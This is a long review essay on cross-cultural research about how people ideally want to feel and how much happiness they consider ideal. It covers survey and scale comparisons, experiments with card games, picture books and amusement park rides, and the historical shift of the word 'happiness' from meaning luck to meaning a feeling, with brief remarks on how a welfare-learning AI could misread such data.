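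"Exciting" is also ambiguous. According to the chapter, excitement can include fear, and danger is part of what makes some activities exciting. The Affect Valuation Index partly avoids this problem by using several words for excited states. Both methods still depend on translation. If the word for "exciting" suggests risk in one language and fun in another, that difference would shift a whole country's answers.

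A forced choice is best at showing what people would give up, but it doesn't show how strongly they feel or whether they would be happier with some of each. Ratings can show that someone wants plenty of both, but not what they would give up. A system that learned only from the Gallup answers might therefore infer that most people have little use for excitement, even though, when a rating scale was used, the average person wanted to feel excited more than half the time.

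### How satisfied an ideal person would be

Besides the kind of good feeling people want, cultures may differ in how much happiness they consider ideal. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* that wanting as much happiness as possible is typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies. They combined an older survey of 7,167 people in 41 countries with their own survey of 12,819 people in 49. The abstract gives the total as 61 countries, but the main analysis includes 66.

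Both surveys used a standard questionnaire on life satisfaction, with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". People answered it once for themselves and once for an ideal person. In the newer survey, they rated how well each statement would describe "the ideal or perfect person" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (exactly). Krys and colleagues count a score of 3 as a little happy, 5 as moderately happy and 7 as very happy.

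Ninety-seven per cent put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15 per cent put it at the maximum. More than 70 per cent set an ideal above their own current level. Roughly a quarter did not, even though their own happiness was below the top of the scale.

The level of happiness people considered ideal differed widely between countries. In Germany 86 per cent of people put it at "very happy" or higher, as did 84 per cent in Iceland. In Bhutan 81.5 per cent put it below "very happy", as did at least 70 per cent in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan. Bhutan's place near the bottom is a little surprising, because the country is famous for measuring Gross National Happiness.

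North-western Europe averages 7.45 and the rest of the world 6.51, a substantial gap of just under one point on a nine-point scale. Krys and colleagues report this gap as d = 1.93. That figure is not comparable with the values for ideal feelings, none of which exceeded 0.85, because it was calculated by dividing the gap by the spread among country averages, which vary much less than individuals do.

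Countries where people are more satisfied also tend to have a higher ideal level of satisfaction, so the researchers held actual satisfaction constant. An overall index of how WEIRD a country is still had a correlation of 0.51 with its ideal level. Latin America helps to separate ideal from actual satisfaction, because people there are about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but have lower ideal levels.

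But the pattern has many exceptions. In the researchers' chart of national ideals, Australia is close to the bottom, the United States sits next to China in the lower half, and Mexico is above Norway. "North-western and central European" might describe the top of the chart better than "Western".

Krys and colleagues also suggest that people in north-western Europe could aim for more than survival because the Gulf Stream keeps their winters mild, natural disasters are few and infectious diseases were historically less common. Countries with such conditions do have higher ideals, but this correlation does little to test the explanation. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, religion and economic development as well as their climate, so it is very hard to tell which of these raised their ideals.

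The practical warning is more convincing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, told Japan's government to address its students' low life satisfaction. The students' average was above the midpoint of the scale, and the organisation's experts had not considered that Japanese people might also have a lower ideal. A lower ideal doesn't prove that the students were fine, since people can lower their hopes to match a hard life. But an adviser, human or artificial, who assumes that everyone is aiming for the top of the scale will decide that some people are falling short when those people don't think so.

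### Moderation in other goods

Happiness is one of several good things that people want in limited amounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* describes two studies that Hornsey and colleagues published in 2018. In the first, 2,392 people from nine countries and territories gave their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life. On average, they wanted about 70 to 80 per cent of what was possible.

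People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan set lower ideals for happiness than people in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. Hornsey and colleagues attribute this to holistic thinking, which has roots in Buddhism, Hinduism and Confucianism. People who think this way expect life to keep changing and to contain contradictions, so they can consider a life good even if it includes a little sadness.

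The second study, of 6,874 people in 27 countries, tested whether collectivism, the priority of the group over the individual, might be the real cause. The Philippines and Indonesia have collectivist cultures without the holistic tradition, and they had the third- and fourth-highest ideals. That is good evidence against the idea that people in collectivist cultures always have moderate ideals.

It also fits poorly with the findings of Krys and colleagues, who found that individualist countries have higher ideals and whose chart places Indonesia among the countries with lower ones. But Hornsey's team asked people about their own ideal levels of several goods, while Krys's team asked how an ideal person would judge their life. In a culture that prizes constant self-improvement, as Japan's does, people might think an ideal person would never be fully satisfied, even if most of them would like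 to be satisfied themselves. Krys and colleagues accept that their wording may have captured what people think they ought to be as well as what they hope to be. Until researchers ask the same people both questions, a country's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

### Whether people just avoid the top of the scale

Someone who never gives full marks will seem to want only moderate happiness. The scale used by Krys and colleagues encourages people to avoid the maximum, because choosing it means that a statement describes the ideal person "exactly". A cautious respondent might stop at 8 while wanting as much happiness as possible. The same caution could explain some of the people who apparently didn't want to be happier. A person who never goes above 7 might give 7 for both actual and ideal satisfaction, and so look content.

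Krys and colleagues reply that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries than in WEIRD ones. If answering habits explained the results, north-western Europe should have some of the lowest ideals, but it has the highest. This argument works well for the contrast between Germany and Nigeria or Pakistan, because extreme answering should have raised ideals in the latter two.

The reply is weaker for East Asia. Surveys in which people rate feelings suggest that East Asians prefer moderate answers, and Japan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan are all near the bottom of the chart. Holding actual satisfaction constant removes part of this bias, because people who prefer moderate answers give them for both ideal and actual satisfaction. It can't remove all of it, because the habit distorts ratings of ideals more than ratings of actual levels, as it does in the surveys of feelings.

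The studies by Hornsey and colleagues don't settle the matter either. People in holistic cultures gave lower ideals for several goods at once, which could mean that they valued moderation in everything or that they disliked high numbers. But people in the Philippines and Indonesia gave high ideals, which rules out a dislike of high numbers shared by all of Asia.

Modesty, a separate problem from caution about scales, could also affect the Gallup poll, because telling an interviewer that one wants an exciting life may sound boastful or irresponsible in some places. The most reasonable conclusion is that national differences in ideal happiness are real, but the East Asian figures are probably somewhat too low.

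### An American and a Japanese measure of happiness

Comparing how much happiness people want also assumes that the questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere. Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Happiness around the world*, tested this with two scales in 63 countries. The American scale has four items, including one on whether people are happier or less happy than their peers. The Japanese scale has nine, including one on whether people feel their life is "just as happy as that of others around me". It is based on the idea that happiness depends on getting on well with others, being free of worries and being on a par with everyone else.

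The 15,368 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 22. For each country the researchers calculated reliability, which measures how consistently people answer the different items on a scale. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

| Region | American scale | Japanese scale |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| English-speaking West | 0.88 | 0.85 |
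| Southern Europe | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| East Asia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Latin America | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Middle East | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Africa | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Both scales have an average reliability of 0.84 across countries, but the American scale's varies much more, from 0.59 in Senegal to 0.94 in the United Kingdom. It tends to be higher in countries that are culturally closer to the United States (a correlation of 0.57). The Japanese scale's reliability never falls below 0.74 and is unrelated to cultural closeness to the United States. Gardiner and colleagues take this as a sign that the Japanese idea of happiness makes sense to more of the world.

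That may be so, but a single item accounts for some of the difference. For the last item on the American scale, respondents read a description of people who are generally not very happy and rate how well it fits them, so a happy person has to give a low number. In Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan, answers to this item were almost unrelated to answers to the other three. The reversed wording may have confused people, which would show little about their idea of happiness. One bad item also weakens a four-item scale more than a nine-item one.

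Both scales have similar scores in the two countries where they originated. The American scale scores 0.87 in the United States and 0.84 in Japan, and the Japanese scale scores 0.84 in the United States and 0.86 in Japan. In every country, people who score high on one scale also tend to score high on the other, although the link is much weaker in Indonesia and Uganda than in Hungary or New Zealand.

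Both scales are least reliable in Africa, where neither the Protestant nor the Buddhist and Confucian ideas behind them have deep roots. Gardiner and colleagues suspect that both leave out something important to happiness there, but their data can't show what it is. To find out, researchers would have to start from what people in those countries say happiness is, as the Japanese researchers did in Japan.

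## Experiments and observed behaviour: where ideal feelings come from and what they change

Experiments can test where people's ideal feelings come from and whether fulfilling them makes a difference, which surveys and polls can't show. In one set of experiments, reported in *Influence and Adjustment Goals*, Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) changed how excited people wanted to feel by giving them different roles in a short card game. If a wish changes that easily, people may want excitement because it helps them do something, rather than because they think a good life is an exciting one.

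### Leading and following a partner

The experiments tested the explanation proposed in 2006, that influencing others makes people want excitement and adjusting to others makes them want calm. In an initial survey of 568 students, European Americans cared much more about influencing others than Hong Kong Chinese did (d = 1.08) and less about adjusting to others (d = 0.66). But both groups, and the Asian Americans surveyed, rated influence above adjustment.

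Students who cared more about influence tended to want more excitement, but the correlation was only 0.23. When Tsai and colleagues held influence goals constant, the gap in ideal excitement between European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese fell from 0.10 to 0.05 points and was no longer statistically significant. Half the gap remained, so their conclusion that influence goals fully explained it seems too strong. Adjustment goals explained even less of the gap in ideal calm, which fell from 0.13 to 0.10.

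A survey also can't show whether wanting influence makes people want excitement or wanting excitement makes them want influence, so the researchers next assigned the goals at random. Ninety women worked in pairs, each with the same set of cards showing abstract shapes. One woman, the "Leader", chose 12 cards, put them in whatever order made sense to her and described them to her partner, the "Matcher", who tried to reproduce the order. After eight cards the experimenter interrupted and asked both women how they felt and how they would ideally like to feel "right now". Leaders wanted more excitement than Matchers did (d = 0.45). Matchers wanted somewhat more calm, but that difference was not significant (d = 0.35). Leaders and Matchers did not differ in how excited or calm they actually felt.

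The word "Leader" alone might have made people think of energy, so in a second experiment, with 94 women, the researchers called the roles "A" and "B". They also had both players first arrange the cards in their own way, so that the follower had to undo her own arrangement. The difference in ideal excitement was again 0.45, and this time the difference in ideal calm was significant (d = 0.39). Actual feelings again did not differ.

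In the third experiment, 140 men and women prepared either to tell a fictitious partner how to build an object from blocks or to follow the partner's directions. While they waited, they chose between two music CDs, one with a surfer on the cover and one with a man meditating above a bay. The odds of choosing the surfing CD were 3.59 times as high among those preparing to give directions. If half the followers chose it, that would mean 78 per cent of the direction-givers did. Nobody had started building yet, so the work itself can't have caused the difference.

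The roles had similar effects in all three cultural groups. Tsai and colleagues suggest that European Americans want more excitement because life in America more often prompts people to influence others. That's plausible, but a card game is weak evidence about the effects of growing up in a culture. The same explanation also implies that European Americans should want less calm than East Asians, but the 2025 meta-analysis did not find this difference.

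### Picture books and meditation classes

Children may learn early in life which feelings to want. In *Learning What Feelings to Desire*, Tsai, Louie and colleagues (2007) coded the expressions on 2,610 faces in 20 bestselling picture books from the United States and 20 from Taiwan. Characters smiled about equally often in both sets of books, but the American books had more excited smiles relative to calm ones (d = 1.03), and their characters did more energetic things (d = 0.77).

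The Taiwanese books differed from the American ones mainly in showing more calm smiles, rather than fewer excited ones. Calm smiles, with closed eyes, made up 11.4 per cent of expressions in the Taiwanese books and 2.9 per cent in the American ones. Excited, open-mouthed smiles made up 5.9 and 7.3 per cent respectively, which is not a significant difference.

Preschoolers' preferences differed in the same direction. European American children chose exciting activities more often than Taiwanese children did (d = 0.63), and they were more likely to say that a big smile was happier than a small one. Asian American children's activity choices fell in between. The researchers excluded children who couldn't tell which smile was excited and which was calm, so these results describe only the children who could. The excluded children made up between a fifth and two fifths of each group.

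To test whether books could cause such preferences, the researchers read one of two stories to each of 77 preschoolers. In one, a child splashes in a pool and drums loudly, while in the other the child floats and drums softly. In both, the mother praises the child and the text describes the child as happy. Children who heard the exciting story then chose more exciting activities for a "perfect playground" than those who heard the calm one (d = 0.66), and their odds of saying that the excited smile was the happier one were 7.6 times as high.

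The story did not significantly affect which smiling face the children said they would rather be, although that question comes closest to asking a preschooler about ideal affect. So the story changed what the children thought happiness looks like more clearly than how they wanted to feel. The researchers tested them right after the story, so the effect may not have lasted. A welfare-learning system trained on picture books from one country could likewise come to associate happiness with one kind of smile.

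In *Buddhist-inspired meditation increases the value of calm*, Koopmann-Holm, Sze and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned adults to a meditation class, an improvisational theatre class or no class. After eight weeks, the meditators valued calm more than the others did, but they didn't feel any calmer, and they didn't differ in how much excitement they wanted. This is good evidence that a cultural practice can change an adult's ideal. But because the meditators wanted more calm without feeling more of it, they ended up further from their ideal than they would otherwise have been.

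### Official smiles and sympathy cards

American leaders in government, business and universities are 6.25 times as likely as Chinese leaders to show an excited smile in their official photographs, according to Tsai. *Leaders' smiles reflect cultural differences in ideal affect* (2016) extended the comparison to ten nations. The researchers measured the ideal feelings of 1,267 students and, about eight years later, coded the smiles of 3,372 legislators from the same countries. Legislators showed more excited smiles in countries where students had wanted to feel more excitement, and more calm smiles where students had wanted to feel more calm. Neither national wealth, democracy nor the students' actual feelings explained the pattern.

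The study uses thousands of photographs but compares only ten countries, so one or two unusual countries could strongly affect the result. Official portraits also show how politicians want to appear to voters, so they are better evidence of what a culture approves of than of how the politicians themselves would like to feel.

Sympathy cards differ even between Western countries. In Tsai's account, North American cards use more positive words than German ones and show more living things, such as blooming flowers where a German card might show shrivelled leaves. European Americans also report wanting to avoid negative feelings more than Germans do. That fits the rating surveys, in which European Americans and East Asians differed more over unpleasant feelings than over excitement or calm.

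### Choosing products, doctors and strangers

People who want more excitement tend to choose stimulating lotions and teas over soothing ones, and running over walking. They are also more likely to choose a doctor who promotes a "dynamic" lifestyle over one who promotes a "relaxed" lifestyle, and to follow that doctor's recommendations. Asian Americans are less likely than European Americans to choose doctors who emphasise excitement, and they remember less of those doctors' advice. Tsai therefore suggests that doctors should consider how their patients want to feel.

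Similar preferences influence how people treat strangers. In a game where players could share money with someone they saw only in a picture, European Americans gave more to people who looked excited, while Koreans gave more to people who looked calm. Players had more trust in people whose expressions matched their own ideal feelings, which partly explained why they gave them more. Trust also partly explained the choice of doctor.

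A system that learns what is good for people from their choices could easily misread these choices. Someone who chooses a lively doctor may find that doctor trustworthy without wanting a livelier life. Most of these studies also measured ideals without changing them, so some other trait could cause both the ideal and the choice. Researchers often control for people's actual feelings, but they can't control for every possible trait.

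### Whether people enjoy what fits their ideal

If ideal affect matters to people, they should enjoy activities more when those activities produce the feelings they want. Chim, Hogan and colleagues (2017) tested this in four studies, reported in *Valuing Calm Enhances Enjoyment of Calming (vs. Exciting) Amusement Park Rides*.

In the first study, 58 American students recalled calming and exciting events from their lives. Those who wanted more calm remembered enjoying the calming events more, relative to the exciting ones. This result appeared only when the researchers took into account how much excitement each student wanted.

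The second study took place at an amusement park in Vancouver, where 59 people rode a Ferris wheel and 87 a roller coaster. People who wanted more calm enjoyed the Ferris wheel more. Someone one standard deviation higher in ideal calm was about 0.4 standard deviations higher in enjoyment. Ideal calm was not significantly related to enjoyment of the roller coaster. But the riders had chosen which ride to queue for, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

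The third study dealt with this by taking European American and Hong Kong Chinese students to amusement parks and asking them to go on both a gentle sky lift and a freefall ride. Five Hong Kong students refused the freefall, which left 53 people. As before, those who wanted more calm enjoyed the gentle ride more, relative to the freefall, and this link did not differ significantly between the two groups.

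In the fourth study, the researchers tried to change how calm people wanted to be. They told students that they would later play a game in which a headset sensor controlled a floating ball. Half were asked to prepare by breathing deeply and relaxing their bodies, and half by energizing mind and body. In a pilot study, the first instruction had made people want to be calmer without making them feel calmer. The second had not made people want more excitement, so the students given it became the comparison group. Before the game, 105 students spent six minutes on a treadmill, at an effort close to either walking or running, and rated how much they enjoyed it.

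| Instruction | Average enjoyment, low intensity | Average enjoyment, high intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Be at ease | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Energize | 3.12 | 3.34 |

Chim and colleagues present this as evidence that wanting calm increases enjoyment of calming activities relative to exciting ones. The table supports that relative claim, but most of the difference came from the hard exercise. People told to be at ease enjoyed the gentle exercise about as much as those told to energize, but they enjoyed the hard exercise much less. Teaching people to want calm may therefore reduce their enjoyment of energetic activities more than it increases their enjoyment of quiet ones. However, the comparison group was not neutral, because being told to energize may have made running more fun.

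The results for excitement are much weaker. In the first study, people who wanted more excitement remembered enjoying exciting events more, relative to calming ones. But wanting excitement did not predict enjoyment of either ride in the second study, or of the freefall relative to the sky lift in the third. *The key to happiness depends on how you ideally want to feel*, a thesis in the same line of research, reports that people who wanted more excitement expected to enjoy an exciting ride more but did not enjoy it significantly more at the time. Chim and colleagues suspect that a freefall ride isn't much like the exciting events that students recalled, such as getting into college, but nobody had tested this explanation when they offered it.

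Ideal feelings may affect what people expect and remember more than what they experience. Tsai's *Dynamics of ideal affect* describes a study of amusement park rides in Hong Kong that found this pattern. This makes it harder to learn about welfare from reviews, diaries or surveys, because these mostly rely on memory. Someone who admires excitement might recall a holiday as more enjoyable than it was.

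Wanting a feeling can also make people feel it less. Chim and colleagues cite an experiment by Mauss and colleagues (2011) in which some participants read an article praising extreme happiness and others read about the benefits of accurate judgement. After watching an amusing film, the first group felt less happy than the second. Perhaps the film, though pleasant, made them less happy than they now thought they should be.

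### The gap between ideal and actual feelings

The 2006 studies linked depression to falling short of one's ideal feelings. Later studies in several cultures found the same link, and also linked falling short to physical symptoms and lower life satisfaction.

In the 2006 findings, the shortfall that mattered most differed between cultures, but it is less certain that this holds generally. Tsai's 2017 review describes a study in which the gap between actual and ideal excitement and the gap between actual and ideal calm each predicted distress and lower life satisfaction, among both White Americans and Taiwanese. In the same study, people who wanted more excitement were less satisfied with their lives than others who felt equally excited, and this link was stronger for White Americans. So a large gap may be a useful warning sign in many places, but there isn't much support for watching for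 a different gap in each culture.

The link between depression and the gap between people's ideal and actual feelings is hard to interpret. Depression makes people feel less excited and less calm, so it would widen the gap even if their ideals had no effect on their health. Holding actual feelings constant shows whether the ideal predicts anything further, but not whether lowering someone's ideal would make them better off. In American samples, people who want extreme happiness tend to have more depressive symptoms, but people who are already depressed might also long for happiness more than others do.

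The link between negative feelings and poor health also seems to depend on how people regard those feelings. In a German sample aged 14 to 88, the link was weaker among people who valued negative feelings more. An AI that treated every bad mood as equally harmful would not account for this difference.

### A means or an end

A driver on a motorway at night wants to feel alert without thinking that alertness makes life worth living. The card games suggest that people can want excitement in the same way. Chance decided who led and who followed, and it's hard to believe that anyone's view of the good life changed during the game. The simplest explanation is that leaders wanted excitement because it would help them lead. In the CD experiment, the researchers made this purpose explicit by telling participants that music could improve their performance and asking which CD would help them most in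 their role.

The roles shifted ideal excitement by 0.45, more than the 0.32 gap between European Americans and East Asians in the meta-analysis. The comparison is rough, because the players rated how they wanted to feel at that moment, while survey respondents rated how they wanted to feel in a typical week.

That difference in timing is also the best reply to the argument, since someone can want energy during a meeting and still prefer a calm life. Clobert, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Valuing High Arousal Negative States Increases Negative Responses Toward Outgroups Across Cultures*, accept that momentary and general ideals can differ. In two studies that Tsai describes in *Dynamics of ideal affect*, researchers asked people repeatedly over the course of a day how they felt and how they wanted to feel, and ideal feelings varied less than actual ones. Tsai takes this to mean that people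 keep a general idea of how they want to feel across situations. That idea may be less fixed for some people than for others, since Chinese Americans' momentary ideals varied more than European Americans' did.

It is less clear whether that general idea lasts for years. Students' ideals matched legislators' smiles eight years later, and European Americans have continued to want more excitement than East Asians, but these findings describe groups. According to Tsai's 2017 review, research on how ideals develop over a lifetime has compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they age. Individuals' long-term ideals may well be stable, but these studies don't establish it.

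Even if people's ideal feelings were stable, that wouldn't show that they want those feelings for their own sake. Most people want money throughout their adult lives, but mostly for what it can buy. Similarly, a sales manager might want to feel energetic throughout a thirty-year career of persuading customers, then lose interest in the feeling after retiring.

People sometimes want feelings that hardly anyone would count as part of a good life. Clobert and colleagues asked 227 European Americans to imagine that someone from another cultural group made them uncomfortable at school, work or home. Those who generally wanted to feel more anger, fear and similar states thought harmful responses were more appropriate and said they would be more likely to respond that way. Wanting these states also predicted negative responses in Canada and Taiwan. One plausible reason for wanting anger is that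 it helps people confront a threat, but helping them feel it could hurt someone else.

Other results suggest that people don't want particular feelings only because they are useful. In the CD experiment, European Americans' odds of choosing the exciting music were 2.7 times those of Hong Kong Chinese, whichever role they had. That difference might reflect what people enjoy for its own sake, although it could also come from a long habit of trying to influence others. People who wanted calm also enjoyed the Ferris wheel more, even though they had no partner to adjust to.

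The treadmill study makes the distinction even less clear. Students began to want calm because they thought it would help them in a game, and that wish seems to have changed how much they enjoyed running, which had nothing to do with being calm. A feeling first wanted as a means can apparently become part of how someone judges other experiences.

To test whether people want excitement for its own sake or as a means to something else, experimenters could tell leaders in a card game that they had already succeeded, then ask how they wanted to feel. If the leaders no longer wanted extra excitement, they had probably wanted it as a means. An AI that kept such people excited but made all their decisions would stop them from doing what they wanted the excitement for.

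## Dictionaries, word histories and everyday definitions: happiness as luck

Research on ideal affect treats happiness as a feeling, but a welfare-learning system that reads text in many languages will also find the word for happiness used to mean good luck. Oishi, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures*, looked for this meaning in dictionaries, presidential speeches and books. They found it in most of the dictionaries, and found that American presidents had largely stopped using it by about 1920. But when other researchers asked people in 12 countries what happiness was, hardly anyone mentioned luck.

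### Dictionaries from 30 nations

Oishi and colleagues asked a collaborator in each nation to pick the local word or words closest to the English "happiness", look them up in the country's most authoritative dictionary and translate the definitions. Two research assistants then rated how prominent luck or good fortune was in each entry, giving a 3 if it was the first definition, a 2 if it was the second, a 1 if it came lower down and a 0 if it was absent.

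The dictionary entry for the Norwegian word *lykke* lists destiny and coincidence first. The second definition covers a fortunate destiny, luck and congratulations, the third is good living conditions, and the fourth is a deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment and well-being. An assistant who counted destiny as a kind of luck would give *lykke* a 3, while a stricter one would give it a 2.

Luck or fortune appeared in the entries for 24 of the 30 nations. It was absent for the United States, Spain, Argentina, Ecuador, India and Kenya. (Oishi's 2018 chapter puts Kenya among the 24 and leaves out South Africa, probably by mistake, since the Afrikaans *geluk* covers fortune and the Swahili *furaha* does not.)

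The two assistants' average ratings for luck were 1.53 and 1.58, about halfway between a secondary definition and a peripheral one. In a typical entry, luck is one meaning of happiness but not the first. Oishi and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that good luck and favourable conditions have been the most frequent definition of happiness across cultures and time.

Definitions of happiness sometimes differ between countries that share a language. Australian dictionaries include luck, but the American one doesn't. Among the four Spanish-speaking countries, only Guatemala's entry includes it. Oishi and colleagues see the influence of local history and culture in these differences. But the Ecuadorian entry comes from a dictionary by the Royal Spanish Academy, so it is poor evidence about Ecuador.

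### How far to trust the count

The count of 24 depends on what the assistants accepted as luck. They included favourable life circumstances, so Romania qualified even though its translated entry has no mention of luck and the closest wording is "good, favorable". Ecuador did not qualify, although its entry includes a lack of trouble, which also sounds like a favourable circumstance.

The assistants also worked from translations. The collaborators for China and Singapore used dictionaries with the same title, but one translated the definition of *kuaile* as excited or relaxing, and the other as feeling fortunate or satisfied. Unless the editions differ, the second translator introduced the idea of good fortune.

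The choice of word also affects the result. In Brazil, the first collaborator chose *alegria* and *alegre*, whose entries are about joy, entertainment and being slightly drunk. A second collaborator chose *felicidade*, whose entry includes luck and good fortune, and the researchers averaged the ratings for all three words. If they had relied on the first answer, they would have recorded no luck sense for Brazil. They got second opinions for 17 nations and Brazil was the only disagreement, which is reassuring, but for another 11 non-English-speaking nations they had only one person's choice. Every collaborator also started from an English word, so the researchers would get a "word for happiness" from any language, even one whose speakers divide up the subject differently.

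Some of the sources are odd. The Hindi definition comes from a website, and the Punjabi one from a dictionary published in 1895. Webster's 1895 edition lists good luck first, so using it would have given the United States a score of 3 instead of 0.

Delle Fave, Brdar and colleagues (2016), in *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations*, collected new dictionary entries for 12 countries, which allow a partial check of those used by Oishi and colleagues. Their appendix, *Dictionary definitions of happiness across countries*, has almost the same definition of *lykke*. But their Italian entry doesn't mention luck, whereas Oishi and colleagues had found it in an Italian dictionary from 1988. For India, the result depends on the language, because luck is missing from the Hindi entries in both studies but the Tamil word *machilchi* can mean being fortunate. A single score for a whole nation is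 therefore not very informative.

Oishi and colleagues went on to compare the luck scores with six characteristics of the nations:

| National characteristic | Correlation with luck score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported happiness | −0.41 | 0.029 |
| Distance from the equator | 0.36 | 0.049 |
| Past prevalence of infectious disease | −0.29 | 0.125 |
| Income per person | 0.13 | 0.509 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.555 |
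| Foreign-born immigrants | −0.07 | 0.702 |

They did not correct for running several tests. If none of the six characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The chance of two would be about 3 per cent, so the first two rows may not be due to chance. But the usual correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, and both are well above that. The nations also aren't independent, since the 30 of them share 22 languages and three of the six without a luck sense are Spanish-speaking.

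The explanation for latitude is also weak. Oishi and colleagues suggest that people in harsh climates had less control over their lives and so came to see happiness as luck. For the same reason, they thought the luck sense might be more common in poorer, more collectivist and more disease-ridden countries. All three correlations are slightly in the opposite direction.

The word itself could produce the link with reported happiness. If a language's word for happiness suggests rare good luck, its speakers may say they are happy less often than English speakers whose lives feel just as good. A system that learned about welfare by comparing the answers directly would rate these speakers as worse off, when the difference may be only in what the word means.

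### From good fortune to good feeling

The luck sense is much older than these dictionaries. In the *Liji*, a Chinese classic on rites written between the fifth and first centuries BC, *fu* means fortunate, lucky and free of obstacles. The Greek poet Hesiod used *eudaimon*, which translators often render as "happy", alongside a word for lucky.

Aristotle thought happiness consisted in a life of contemplation and virtue, but that people also needed external things such as friends, health and resources. His example was Priam, the king of Troy in Greek legend, who was virtuous all his life and then lost his position, wealth and family in a war. According to Oishi and colleagues, Plato would still have called Priam's life happy, but Aristotle would not. Aristotle was making a claim about what a good life requires, and he could have made it in a language with separate words for luck and happiness.

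Oishi and colleagues follow the historian Darrin McMahon, who argues that Christian and Enlightenment thinkers gradually came to see happiness as within human control. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas taught that people could reach a partial happiness in this life through faith, hope and charity. By the eighteenth century, the main question had changed from how to be saved to how to be happy.

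Lomas, Case and colleagues (2021), in *A global history of happiness*, date the English word "happy" to the late fourteenth century and "happiness" to the early sixteenth. Both words implied good luck at first. "Happiness" began to mean a state of mind around the 1590s, and the luck sense survived alongside this new meaning for more than three centuries.

Oishi and colleagues traced the decline of the luck meaning of happiness through the editions of Webster's unabridged dictionary in the University of Virginia's library. The 1850 edition gives agreeable sensations as the first definition of happiness and good luck as the second. From 1894 to 1910, good luck comes first. Two versions from 1936 list the two definitions in different orders, and the 1961 edition marks good fortune as archaic.

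So the feeling sense was already listed first in 1850, which doesn't fit a simple shift from luck to feeling. The 1961 edition also lists the archaic sense first, ahead of the one people used, and the current Merriam-Webster entry starts with a sense it marks as obsolete. The first definition in these dictionaries is evidently not always the main one. This is a problem for the study of 30 nations, because its scoring treated the first definition as the main one.

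Dictionaries are slow to record changes, so the researchers also examined the State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2010. Two coders who didn't know the hypotheses judged whether each use of "happy" or "happiness" referred to good luck or fortune. These uses became less common over time (a correlation of −0.37 with the year) and dropped steeply after Woodrow Wilson's presidency, around 1920. Andrew Jackson congratulated Congress in 1833 on the "happy condition of our beloved country". In 2003 George W. Bush spoke of seniors who were happy with Medicare.

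Presidents also came to use "happy" and "happiness" less often in any sense, and that decline was even stronger (−0.47). Part of the fall in the luck sense could therefore reflect the overall fall. Oishi and colleagues report that their basic findings hold when they use the average rating of each use instead of a count, which suggests that the meaning changed too. Still, "luck" only loosely describes the sense that disappeared. In 1812, James Madison attributed the country's happy condition to high wages and the ease of making a living, so he was describing prosperity that he thought he could explain.

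The third source was Google's collection of American books from 1800 to 2008. Before 1920, "happy nation" appeared 2.82 times as often as "happy person". After 1920, "happy person" appeared more than five times as often as "happy nation". The change came at about the same time as in the speeches, but it is less direct evidence that the meaning of "happy" changed. It shows that writers began to apply the word to individuals instead of countries, but they may still have meant "lucky".

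Oishi and colleagues suspect that as Americans grew richer they felt more in control of their lives, and the idea of happiness as luck came to seem out of date. They point to the cars, consumer credit and cheerful advertising of the 1920s. This may be right, but income was almost perfectly correlated with the year (0.99), so anything else that changed steadily over those two centuries would fit the data about as well.

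A word's meaning can also change while its parts stay the same. The modern Chinese word *xingfu* still contains *fu*, but *The meaning of “happiness” (xìngfú)* translates it loosely as a belief that one is loved and cared for.

### What people say happiness is

Delle Fave and colleagues asked 2,799 city dwellers aged 30 to 60, in 12 countries, "What is happiness for you?" They used the most common local word for happiness, so Norwegians answered a question about *lykke*. They split each reply into separate ideas and kept up to six per person, which gave 7,551 in all.

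Only 13 of those answers, or 0.17 per cent, mentioned luck or fortune, while 48 people replied that happiness doesn't exist. Yet eight of the 13 dictionary entries in the appendix (India has two) include luck or fortune, if the obsolete American sense counts. Dictionaries are therefore a poor guide to what people in these countries think of first.

Answers about a state of mind most often described what the researchers call inner harmony, which covers inner peace, balance, contentment and a general sense of physical and mental well-being. It accounts for almost 30 per cent of these psychological answers and about one in eight of all answers. Just over a quarter of the participants mentioned it at least once, ranging from 12 per cent in Croatia to 49 per cent in Italy. It was the most common psychological answer in every country except Croatia, where satisfaction came first.

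Researchers usually associate harmony with East Asia. This study had no East Asian sample, yet harmony was popular in Italy, Hungary and New Zealand. That fits the Gallup poll, in which most people in nearly every country preferred a calm life.

Part of harmony's lead comes from how the researchers sorted the answers. They put serenity and tranquillity under harmony, and joy and enthusiasm under positive emotions. Without contentment and general well-being, the harmony category would shrink by a third. People in different places also meant different things by harmony. Among those who mentioned it, 70 per cent of Norwegians spoke of balance, compared with 8 per cent of South Indians. The South Indians mostly spoke of contentment or inner peace.

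Almost 58 per cent of all the answers named circumstances such as family, friends, health, work and money rather than a state of mind. In Norway, 61 per cent of participants mentioned family and 26 per cent their standard of living, which is close to the third definition of *lykke*. So chance has almost vanished from people's answers, but many still describe happiness as involving favourable circumstances. Because Oishi and colleagues counted favourable circumstances as luck, the two studies' results differ less than the figures of 80 per cent and 0.17 per cent suggest.

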